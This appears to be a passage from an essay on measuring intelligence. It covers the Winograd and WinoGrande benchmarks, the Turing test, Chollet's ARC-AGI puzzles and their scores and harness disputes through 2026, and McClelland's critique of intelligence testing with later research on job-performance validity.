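2. The filter trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of 10,000 of these lists, and had each classifier predict the answers to the remaining questions.
3. It removed up to 500 questions that the classifiers had answered correctly at least 75% of the time, and started again with what was left.

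A simple classifier can't do much reasoning about trophies, so if it keeps getting a question right, the wording probably reveals the answer. One discarded pair was about William, who could climb only beginner walls, and Jason, who climbed advanced ones, and the question was which of them was weak or strong. A program can solve it by matching the negative word to the person in the negative half of the sentence.

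About 12,000 WinoGrande questions remained after filtering. People answered 94% of the test questions correctly, while RoBERTa, trained on all the available examples, answered 79.1%. When trained instead on an older set of examples written by students, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on the original Winograd sentences but 58.9% on WinoGrande. A model that had learned to use common sense to interpret pronouns should not have scored 24 points lower on questions that people still found easy.

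Part of the drop came from the filter, which used RoBERTa's own summaries to decide which questions were too easy. The remaining questions were therefore bound to be hard for RoBERTa, just as the first questions in Humanity's Last Exam were bound to be hard for the models that had helped to select them. There was also some evidence that training on WinoGrande had taught RoBERTa something more general, since its score on a different test, about causes and effects, rose from 86.4% to 90.6%. Sakaguchi and colleagues left open how much of the improvement was real.

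WinoGrande's filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, which undid the protection that pairing was supposed to give. Kocijan and colleagues found that more than half of the remaining questions were unpaired. Some questions could still be solved by word association, and others made little sense, such as one about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them".

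It didn't stay hard for long either. A system called UNICORN reached about 91%, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples.

### The organisers' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues had an unusual stake in the outcome. Two of them were among the three people who had proposed the challenge in 2012, and Vid Kocijan, as a graduate student, had built the BERT system that scored 72.5%. They concluded that the challenge had been easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but had failed as a test of common sense.

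Kocijan and colleagues thought the central mistake was to assume that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. Large models had learned enough about language to choose the right noun by other means. As evidence that common sense was still missing, they point to systems that got the pronoun right but couldn't pick out the correct explanation, and to the nonsense that language models still produced when asked about ordinary physical situations.

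Kocijan and colleagues also blame the format. The sentences covered only a small part of what people know about the world. Almost none dealt with crafts or farming, and only one schema dealt with what people know of each other's beliefs. Several researchers suggested early on that systems should explain their answers, but the organisers saw no clear way to mark the explanations and decided against it. Kocijan and colleagues now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense. They suggest larger tasks that are harder to mark, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Their proposal is fairly close to that of Nils Nilsson, who wanted to replace the Turing test with real jobs.

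### How the two tests failed

The fine-tuned systems of 2019 passed the Winograd challenge without having the ability it was meant to test. RoBERTa scored close to humans but did much worse on new problems of the same kind, which is evidence that it lacked that ability. Hofstadter's warning applies well to this case.

GPT-3 is a harder case because nobody had engineered it for this one task. It scored 88.3% without any training on pronoun problems, although the sentences had been online for years and it may have seen some. Kocijan and colleagues cite its failures on other commonsense questions, which are reasonable evidence about GPT-3 but don't settle what later models can do.

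The clearest objection to the Turing test is that capable systems can fail it. GPT-4o, one of the leading AI systems of 2024, could write programs and translate between languages. ELIZA, a set of rules written in the 1960s, could do neither, yet interrogators chose the two as human about equally often. Turing might have accepted this result, since he never said that a machine had to pass to count as thinking.

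A false pass is much harder to show here than it was for Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The models that passed in 2025 could explain checkmate, summarise a contract and write a passable sonnet. People who immediately dismissed the result may have been showing the AI effect. Turing expected that a machine able to do well in open conversation would have broad abilities, and his guess turned out to be better than Hofstadter's about chess.

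But the game provided little evidence of that breadth. Interrogators rarely asked for anything difficult, and the models lost without the persona even though their abilities were the same. People know that GPT-4.5 was a general system because they used it for other things.

Little evidence shows that either test predicts how well a system does useful work. Jones and Bergen compared only a few systems and didn't measure how well they did any job, and the Winograd researchers measured performance on other language tests rather than at work. The Turing test is more relevant to work that consists of short conversations with strangers. Jones and Bergen argue that a model that people can't tell from a person could take over parts of such jobs, and could also be used for fraud. If a company wants to know whether a chatbot could impersonate its staff, a five-minute Turing test is close to a trial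 of the job.

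## The ARC-AGI puzzles

RoBERTa did well on the Winograd sentences after practising on about 40,000 similar ones. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, wanted a test on which that sort of practice would help little. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the set of grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1, along with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper about what the puzzles were supposed to measure (Chollet, 2019).

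### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts a task, and experience is the relevant new information it picks up while practising. If two systems start a card game knowing equally little and play the same number of hands, the one that plays better afterwards is the more intelligent. Skill alone doesn't show intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data.

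For a single task, the definition comes down to this ratio:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Chollet takes the expected value of the ratio for each task, weights it by how much people value the task, and averages over all the tasks in the chosen range. Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs 0.2 units of experience and the second needs 0.6, the first scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.5, because the second used twice as much information, counting priors and experience together.

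Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these terms. In Chollet's example, a system learns that the number −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program that stored both earlier numbers and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. That program is longer, though, and the extra length would have seemed unnecessary from the training examples alone.

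The paper measures this with the lengths of computer programs:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and H(S) is its length. T is the shortest program that does perfectly in training. H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that can turn T into S. The difficulty is 0 if T already works on the test and close to 1 if T is almost no help. Chollet measures priors and experience similarly, by how much they reduce the remaining work of producing S. In the final version of the formula, anything the developers built into the system also lowers the difficulty, so a task is hard only if they hadn't prepared the system for it.

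Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. A practical test therefore has to control them through its design. The ARC puzzles rely only on knowledge that everyone is supposed to have, provide very few examples, and use a different rule for each puzzle.

### Working a puzzle

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours and typically has two to six worked examples. The puzzle below is a small one invented in the same style. Letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

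```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Pair 3             Test

BB...   BB...      ...GG   .....      B....   .....      YY..B
BB...   BB...      ....G   .....      B....   .....      YY..B
..... → .....      RRR.. → RRR..      B.RRR → ..RRR      Y...B → ?
..RRR   .....      RR...   RR...      ..RRR   ..RRR      ....B
.....   .....      .....   .....      .....   .....      .RR..
```

In the first pair, the blue square stays and the red bar disappears. The rule could be to delete anything red, to keep the upper shape, or to keep the shape with more cells. In the second pair, a red shape stays and the shape above it disappears, which rules out the first two. But both surviving shapes were on the left, so the rule could also be to keep the left shape. In the third pair, the left shape disappears and the shape with more cells stays again.

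The test grid has three shapes instead of two, and one is yellow, a colour that appears in none of the examples, so copying an earlier answer won't work. The yellow shape has five cells, the blue bar four and the red bar two, so the answer is a grid with only the yellow shape.

Chollet took the permitted knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that says people are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. Anyone who solves the puzzle above uses the assumptions about objects to see two shapes rather than a scatter of cells, and the assumptions about number to compare them. The puzzles avoid words, arrows and other learned symbols. People find the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that together they solved every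 one.

### Theory or intuition

Hawkins counts ARC among the tests that researchers built from their intuitions about intelligence, but Chollet presents it as the product of a theory. He criticises the Turing test for relying on judges who have no clear definition of intelligence, and he gives his own definition with equations.

The paper lists a few "informally-described intuitions", including the idea that intelligence lies in adaptability rather than skill, and then formalises them as equations. Chollet says he is offering a useful definition of intelligence, not the "one true" definition.

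Stating the intuitions as a theory let Chollet explain what can make a result misleading, which Hofstadter's guess about chess did not do. Under Chollet's definition, a high score means less if the system had extra knowledge or practice. But an ARC score is just the percentage of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for priors or experience, and the equations don't imply that the puzzles should be coloured grids. That choice rests on a judgement that people solve the grids by general reasoning and that a machine would have to do the same. Hawkins is therefore right about the test, though not entirely right about the definition behind it.

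### From 20% to above 90%

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program had a library of small handwritten operations and tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Programs of this type dominated for another three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop later set up to run the contests.

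Language models did even worse. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as putting GPT-3's score at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o's at 5% in 2024. Over those four years, larger models and more training text raised scores on most other tests but barely raised them on ARC-AGI.

Two methods then worked in 2024. Contest teams began to use test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from a puzzle's own examples before it answers. One team reached 53.5% this way, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists another at 55.5%. In December, OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles. Chollet nevertheless called the result a surprising and important advance, because no GPT model had adapted to new tasks like this before.

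The Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format was the same, but the puzzles combined several rules or needed several steps. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24%, well below the 85% needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize estimated that the entry cost 20 cents a puzzle to run.

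| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best contest entry | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | Test-time training, contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, within the cost limit | 75.7% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, with 172 times the computing | 87.5% | – |
| 2025 | Best contest entry | – | 24% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| December 2026 | Best contest entry | – | 91.25% |

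The July figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also scored above 90% on both versions that month.

The Foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. Contestants have to publish their programs, which must run without an internet connection. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles. A contest entry had therefore matched Opus 5's score within about four months, on a small budget.

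### What practice can do

The puzzles were supposed to make practice useless by changing the rule every time. This works against a model that memorises individual answers, but less well against a developer who generates new puzzles by computer, has a model attempt them, and trains it on the solutions that pass an automatic check. After millions of rounds, few of the rules a puzzle-maker is likely to think of will be entirely new to the model.

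*ARC-AGI-3* says that the Foundation believes something like this happened to the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the Foundation sent the model only the numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the ARC colour scheme. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. That doesn't prove that practice had replaced reasoning, since the puzzles are public and people discuss them widely online.

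Some entrants built software specifically for ARC-AGI puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that had GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, ran the program, and fixed its errors. When somebody objected that this approach might not carry over to real applications, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system behind it was meant for general use.

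Very small networks give the clearest evidence of what specialised training can do. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters, about a five-thousandth as many as LLaMa-3.1-405B. Its developers trained it only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses at each. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor.

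The network's vocabulary consists of 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for markers such as the start of a new row. Its developers gave it each cell's row and column numbers to preserve the layout. They made more training puzzles by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and enlarging the existing ones. The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to the test grids. To solve a puzzle, the system turned the grids in several ways, answered each version, turned the answers back, and chose among them.

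The small network's 76% on ARC-AGI-1 is close to o3's 75.7%, although o3 earned its score on a different, semi-private set. But o3 could also write programs and discuss contracts, while the small network can't even read a sentence. Its score is therefore a false pass, much like Deep Blue's, because the network did well on ARC without having general intelligence.

The comparison with Deep Blue is limited because nobody wrote thousands of rules for this network by hand. It learned from examples and solved puzzles whose answers it had never seen. Its score is decent evidence that it can infer rules in small coloured grids, but not that it can infer them anywhere else.

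Chollet's theory predicts this problem. He writes that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and his formula counts relevant experience against a system. All those rotated puzzles would count against the small network, while o3's knowledge of French poetry would barely count against it, because it is irrelevant to grids. But the published score leaves out the formula's denominator, so it can't distinguish efficient learning from heavy practice.

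Small networks have done worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version. The 75-million-parameter network solved about 17% of it, and *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that an earlier network with 7 million parameters scored about 45% on the first version and 8% on the second. This may change, as Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard.

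### Games without instructions

The Foundation changed the format in March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

In one game, cd82, a picture appears in the top-left corner. One key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to work out by experimenting that the aim is to copy the picture by lining up the container before dipping it. An easy opening level shows how the controls work, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

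The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, the level score is

S = (h / a)²

The score squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring is meant to stop systems from earning much credit by trying everything. A system can earn a small bonus by taking slightly fewer actions than people do. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last level makes up a third of the total. Only actions in the game count, not thinking. To save money, the Foundation also stops a model after five times the typical human number of actions, so in practice the system that takes 100 actions would be stopped early and score zero.

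A model can therefore score low despite a fair amount of success. One that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score under 8%.

The Foundation's claim that people can solve all of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, a harder standard. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

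At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The scores below are from private games, except where the table says otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
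| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered how such a model could do so badly at games that ordinary people find reasonably easy.

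The Foundation already had an explanation for the failures of earlier models from its May study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never connected the two. Models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but failed to commit to it.

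OpenAI read that analysis and reviewed Sol's attempts. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that much of the confusion came from the official harness, which deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also cut off the oldest part, and Sol lost its early discoveries.

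OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text as before. The official 7.8% comes from the harder private games, so it can't be compared directly with the 38.3%. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, Sol completed all six levels.

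This is the best example so far of a false failure, because the same model did far better on the same games after a change that gave it no information about how to play them. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but the Foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September showed an even larger effect. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the other harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

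Sol's result makes transcript analyses like the one in May look risky, although it doesn't show that the May analysis was wrong about Opus 4.7, which is a different company's model. Someone who sees a model fail to connect two facts will naturally suspect its reasoning, even when the harness has just deleted the thought that connected them. The harness doesn't fully explain Sol's low score, though, because 38.3% was still below the average human tester's score.

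### The case for a common harness

The Foundation kept its harness plain because it wanted to measure the model, not the people who had prepared it. Similarly, it tests human players who have never heard of the games. A harness can contain a lot of human ingenuity, which the Foundation demonstrated with one that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying human moves.

The Foundation's more serious evidence came from researchers at Duke University, who built a harness while working with a few of the public games. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The high score showed that the model could see the grid and use the controls, but the strategies people had built into the harness didn't transfer to the other game. A plain harness also lets the Foundation compare companies' models on equal terms.

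These are good arguments against software written for the test, but weaker ones against the settings OpenAI used, which are not specific to ARC. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

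The models may also not have been tested on equal terms. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether the Foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% may be partly due to the interfaces.

The Foundation now publishes results from both arrangements. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the "Provider Adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. The adapter run cost less because the model needed less computing to finish the games.

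Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness treats the models alike and rewards good note-taking, a useful ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness in December with 81.2%, according to Faisal. But the scoring rule compares machines with people, and the human players kept their memories between moves. The adapter is fairer for that comparison and closer to how customers use the models.

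### Whether Opus 5 had learned the genre

In July, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. The Foundation attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Anthropic had developed the model after the test's format became public, so it may also have trained Opus 5 on similar games.

Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

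A player who knows a game's rules before making a move has presumably seen similar rules before. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on this genre of game, though results on Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of the ARC games. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

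Both of them could be right. The results suggest that Opus 5 improved at unfamiliar games in general, and improved more at the kind in ARC-AGI-3. We can't tell from one private test how much of the rise came from each, and the two tests use different scales. Ning expected the narrow gains to spread as developers trained on more varied games, which he said had already happened with programming. That is a reasonable hope, but those gains would depend on a great deal of practice, and the first ARC puzzles were meant to measure what a system could do without it.

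### The residual gap

The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that a system with a perfect score is an AGI. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. As AI improves, the gap changes, and the Foundation releases another version. After o3 did well in 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) described ARC-AGI as a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI". ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will look for what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas.

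The Foundation's claim is modest enough to avoid the objection that defeated Hofstadter's view of chess. The Foundation claims only that a system with a low score still lacks something that people have, not that a system must be generally intelligent to solve the puzzles. When systems reach 99.9%, it can say that they no longer lack that particular thing.

That claim can also be wrong. A low score shows a gap only if nothing else caused it, and something else caused a good part of Sol's low score. A rising score shows that the gap is closing only if the system has become better at learning new things, and the small network and the Witness results suggest that practice can raise the score as well. Two players can also finish in the same number of moves for different reasons, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that counting actions against a human baseline doesn't establish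 which ability produced the result, even when the harness is fair and the games are new.

The Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. This is a sensible way to discover weaknesses but a poor way to judge how far AI has to go overall. The low starting score results largely from this selection, as it did with Humanity's Last Exam. The leading models' scores of less than 1% in March 2026 therefore don't mean that they were less than 1% of the way to general intelligence.

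The Foundation sometimes encourages that reading anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* says that its official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. Anyone who read the leaderboard that way would have concluded that AI had covered almost none of the distance in March and 62.7% of it in September, or 99.9% with a different harness. The series has been useful to researchers as a list of things that models couldn't yet do, and Sol's failure led OpenAI to a fault in how people were testing its models. But it has the same weakness as the older tests as a measure of how close models are to general intelligence, because nobody knows how much of general intelligence the games test.

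## Intelligence tests for people, and their use on AI

Researchers have rarely measured both a machine's test score and its usefulness at work, so there is little data on how well chess or the Turing test predicts that usefulness. Psychologists have measured both for people in many hundreds of studies, mostly because employers wanted to know whether a short test could pick out good workers.

In a 1971 lecture at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the main American college entrance test, the Harvard psychologist David McClelland argued that intelligence tests didn't deserve their influence. The published version, *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), says much the same about people as Hawkins later said about AI, and uses "competence" in roughly the same sense.

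### Grades, jobs and social class

McClelland's first complaint was that test makers had mostly checked their tests against school grades. The manual for one set of aptitude tests contained 4,096 validity coefficients, and he found that almost all of them measured how well the tests predicted course grades. This didn't surprise him, since Alfred Binet had taken many of the original intelligence tests from exercises in French schools.

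He also doubted that grades mattered much in later life. He compared eight straight-A students from a class he taught in the late 1940s with eight who had barely passed, and by the early 1960s he couldn't tell the two groups apart by their careers. Sixteen men from one college prove very little, but he also cited a study of scientific researchers in which the most successful third had a college grade average of 2.73 and the least successful third 2.69.

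A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of how well they did at something else. It is 0 if the scores are no help and 1 if they predict perfectly. A coefficient of 0.23 means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, be 0.23 standard deviations above average at the job. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer of two people is also the better worker is

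P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the coefficient. For 0.23 this comes to 57%, against 50% for tossing a coin.

Edwin Ghiselli reviewed 50 years of research and reported that intelligence tests correlated 0.42 with how well people could be trained and 0.23 with how proficient they were at their jobs, with more than 10,000 people behind each figure. McClelland objected that Ghiselli hadn't cited his sources or said how each study measured proficiency. He guessed that many had relied on supervisors' opinions, which can reflect things other than good work. In Chicago, for example, Black police officers whom superiors rated highly also tended to score high on a measure of deference, but there was no such pattern among white officers.

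McClelland also noticed that the correlations were higher for jobs with more status. Ghiselli had found 0.45 for people who sold stocks and bonds but −0.08 for door-to-door canvassers. A bond salesman needed the right accent, clothes and family connections, and children from families with these advantages also did better on tests. Test scores and success might therefore be correlated because both depended on social class. McClelland wrote that if medieval examiners had set tests in Latin, lawyers, doctors and their sons would have scored well.

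His main data on class came from an earlier study of children in one American town, which recorded their IQ in sixth grade and whether they later went to college.

| Family's social and economic status | Higher-IQ children who went to college | Lower-IQ children who went to college |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71% | 18% |
| Low | 23% | 5% |

McClelland pointed out that bright children from poor families were hardly more likely to go to college (23%) than less bright children from richer ones (18%), so class seemed to matter about as much as ability. But children with higher IQs were about 3.9 times as likely to go as the others in the richer families, and 4.6 times as likely in the poorer ones. Class can't explain that difference, at least when divided as crudely as it is in the table. McClelland said only that his reading was as plausible as the usual one.

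### Criterion sampling

Applicants to the Boston police had to take a three-hour intelligence test that included words such as "quell", "pyromaniac" and "lexicon". McClelland imagined someone from the poor district of Roxbury who didn't know these words and had to work as a janitor instead. That person would appear in the statistics as a low scorer with a low-status job, so the test would have helped create the correlation that people cited in its favour.

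He proposed testing people on samples of the activity one wants to predict, which he called criterion sampling. An examiner who wants to know how well somebody drives should give a driving test, not a written test of following directions. To choose police officers, a psychologist should follow officers around, list what they do, and test applicants on a selection from the list. The test's vocabulary section should contain the words officers need when they talk to the public.

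Criterion sampling involves a view of what the job ought to be, as well as how it is currently done. McClelland wrote that if police officers commonly discriminated against Black people, this would not be part of the criterion, because the law forbade it. The test, he wrote, should check that applicants would not discriminate.

He thought it had a particular advantage when people practised. Makers of intelligence tests kept the answers secret because a student who drilled word analogies would score higher without getting better at schoolwork. But practising for a driving test makes a learner a better driver. The small network that trained on thousands of recoloured ARC puzzles was like the student who drilled analogies. A developer who trains a model to reconcile accounts may also be gaming a test, but if the examiner uses new accounts each time, the model should get better at bookkeeping.

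The method also requires a great many tests, as McClelland admitted. One project had identified more than 50 separate skills for a single woodworking apprenticeship, so covering every occupation would take thousands of tests. The same project could assess the manual skills of a petrol station attendant but had no simple measure of whether the attendant was pleasant to customers. McClelland suggested also testing competencies that many jobs share, such as communicating clearly and being patient. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the general abilities he wanted to stop testing, and somebody has to decide which ones matter.

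### The rebuttal

Eighteen years later, Barrett and Depinet (1991), in *A Reconsideration of Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence*, reduced McClelland's article to five claims, reviewed the research on them, and found only limited support.

The first claim was that grades don't predict success at work. McClelland's comparison of sixteen former students was weak evidence, because they had all got into the same college and probably differed less in ability than people in general.

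McClelland also claimed that intelligence tests don't predict success at work, and of his claims this one has held up worst. Ghiselli's correlation of 0.23 was small but positive, and every large review since has also found a positive correlation. McClelland had better grounds for doubting how much of the correlation reflected ability.

He had suggested more than shown that class accounts for the correlation, and the data on children in his own table are evidence against the strong version of that claim.

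The fourth claim, that the tests are unfair to minorities, can mean two things. A test might underestimate how well members of a group would do the job. Or it might predict equally well for every group but still exclude more people from one, because average scores differ. Evidence against the first kind of unfairness doesn't rule out the second, and an employer may have to accept slightly worse prediction to reduce it.

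The last claim was that tests of competencies would predict better. McClelland had acknowledged in 1973 that he offered no hard evidence for this, and had described his proposals as brainstorming.

In their 1994 reply, McClelland and his supporters pointed out that the 1973 article had set out six principles, and that an exchange of rival references was drawing attention away from them. Besides criterion sampling, the principles included testing things that change as people learn, telling candidates how to improve, and having them produce their own responses rather than only pick from a list. The complaint was reasonable, since four of Barrett and Depinet's five claims concern what was wrong with the old tests or grades. But restating the principles couldn't settle whether tests built on them predict better, because that requires comparing both kinds of test with job performance.

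### From 0.51 to 0.31

For more than twenty years, most psychologists compared general mental ability tests with work samples, in which candidates carry out part of the job, using a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. It put the validity of the tests at 0.51 and that of work samples at 0.54. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, reduced these estimates to 0.31 and 0.33.

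Most of the fall in the figure for ability tests comes from a statistical correction. An employer can measure the performance only of people it has hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will all be fairly similar, and the correlation among them will be weaker than it would be among all the applicants. Height predicts success at basketball poorly among professionals for the same reason, since nearly all of them are tall. Psychologists call this range restriction, and a common formula for undoing it is

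r′ = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired, r′ is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores.

The 0.51 came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies by the US Employment Service. In jobs of medium complexity, the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, so Hunter divided the correlation by the square root of 0.60, the reliability of the ratings, which gave 0.36. He then used 1.5 for U. With these numbers the formula gives about 0.50, close to the 0.51 he published.

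Hunter had no scores from applicants, so he pooled the scores of employees in many jobs and used their spread as the spread of applicants for each job. Sackett and colleagues argue that this made U far too large. The employers in these studies hadn't used the test to hire anyone. Most of the people who took it were already in the job, so some other way of choosing staff had narrowed the range of their scores indirectly.

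Indirect restriction is usually slight. Suppose a firm interviews its applicants and hires the better half. The spread of interview scores among the people it hires falls to about 0.6 of what it was. If interview scores and test scores correlate at 0.5, about the highest figure Sackett and colleagues could find for two different hiring methods, the spread of test scores falls only to

√(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²)) ≈ 0.92

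which makes U about 1.09. In 264 later studies of the same test it was 1.06. With that value the formula turns 0.36 into 0.38, not 0.50.

Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they had no trustworthy value for U. Without that correction, Hunter's 0.51 returns to 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 comes from including jobs of every complexity and adding the later American studies and others from Europe, not from range restriction.

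Not everyone accepts the new figure. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice against correcting studies of current employees. Another objection is that an average over all jobs hides how well the tests work in complex jobs. Making no correction probably leaves the estimate a little low, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge, but even with extreme assumptions about hiring, they could raise it only to about 0.34. A value between 0.3 and 0.4 is easier to defend than 0.51 and is still well above zero.

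### How work samples did

| Way of choosing staff | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (set questions for every candidate) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of knowledge for the particular job | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Questionnaire about past experience, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
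| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

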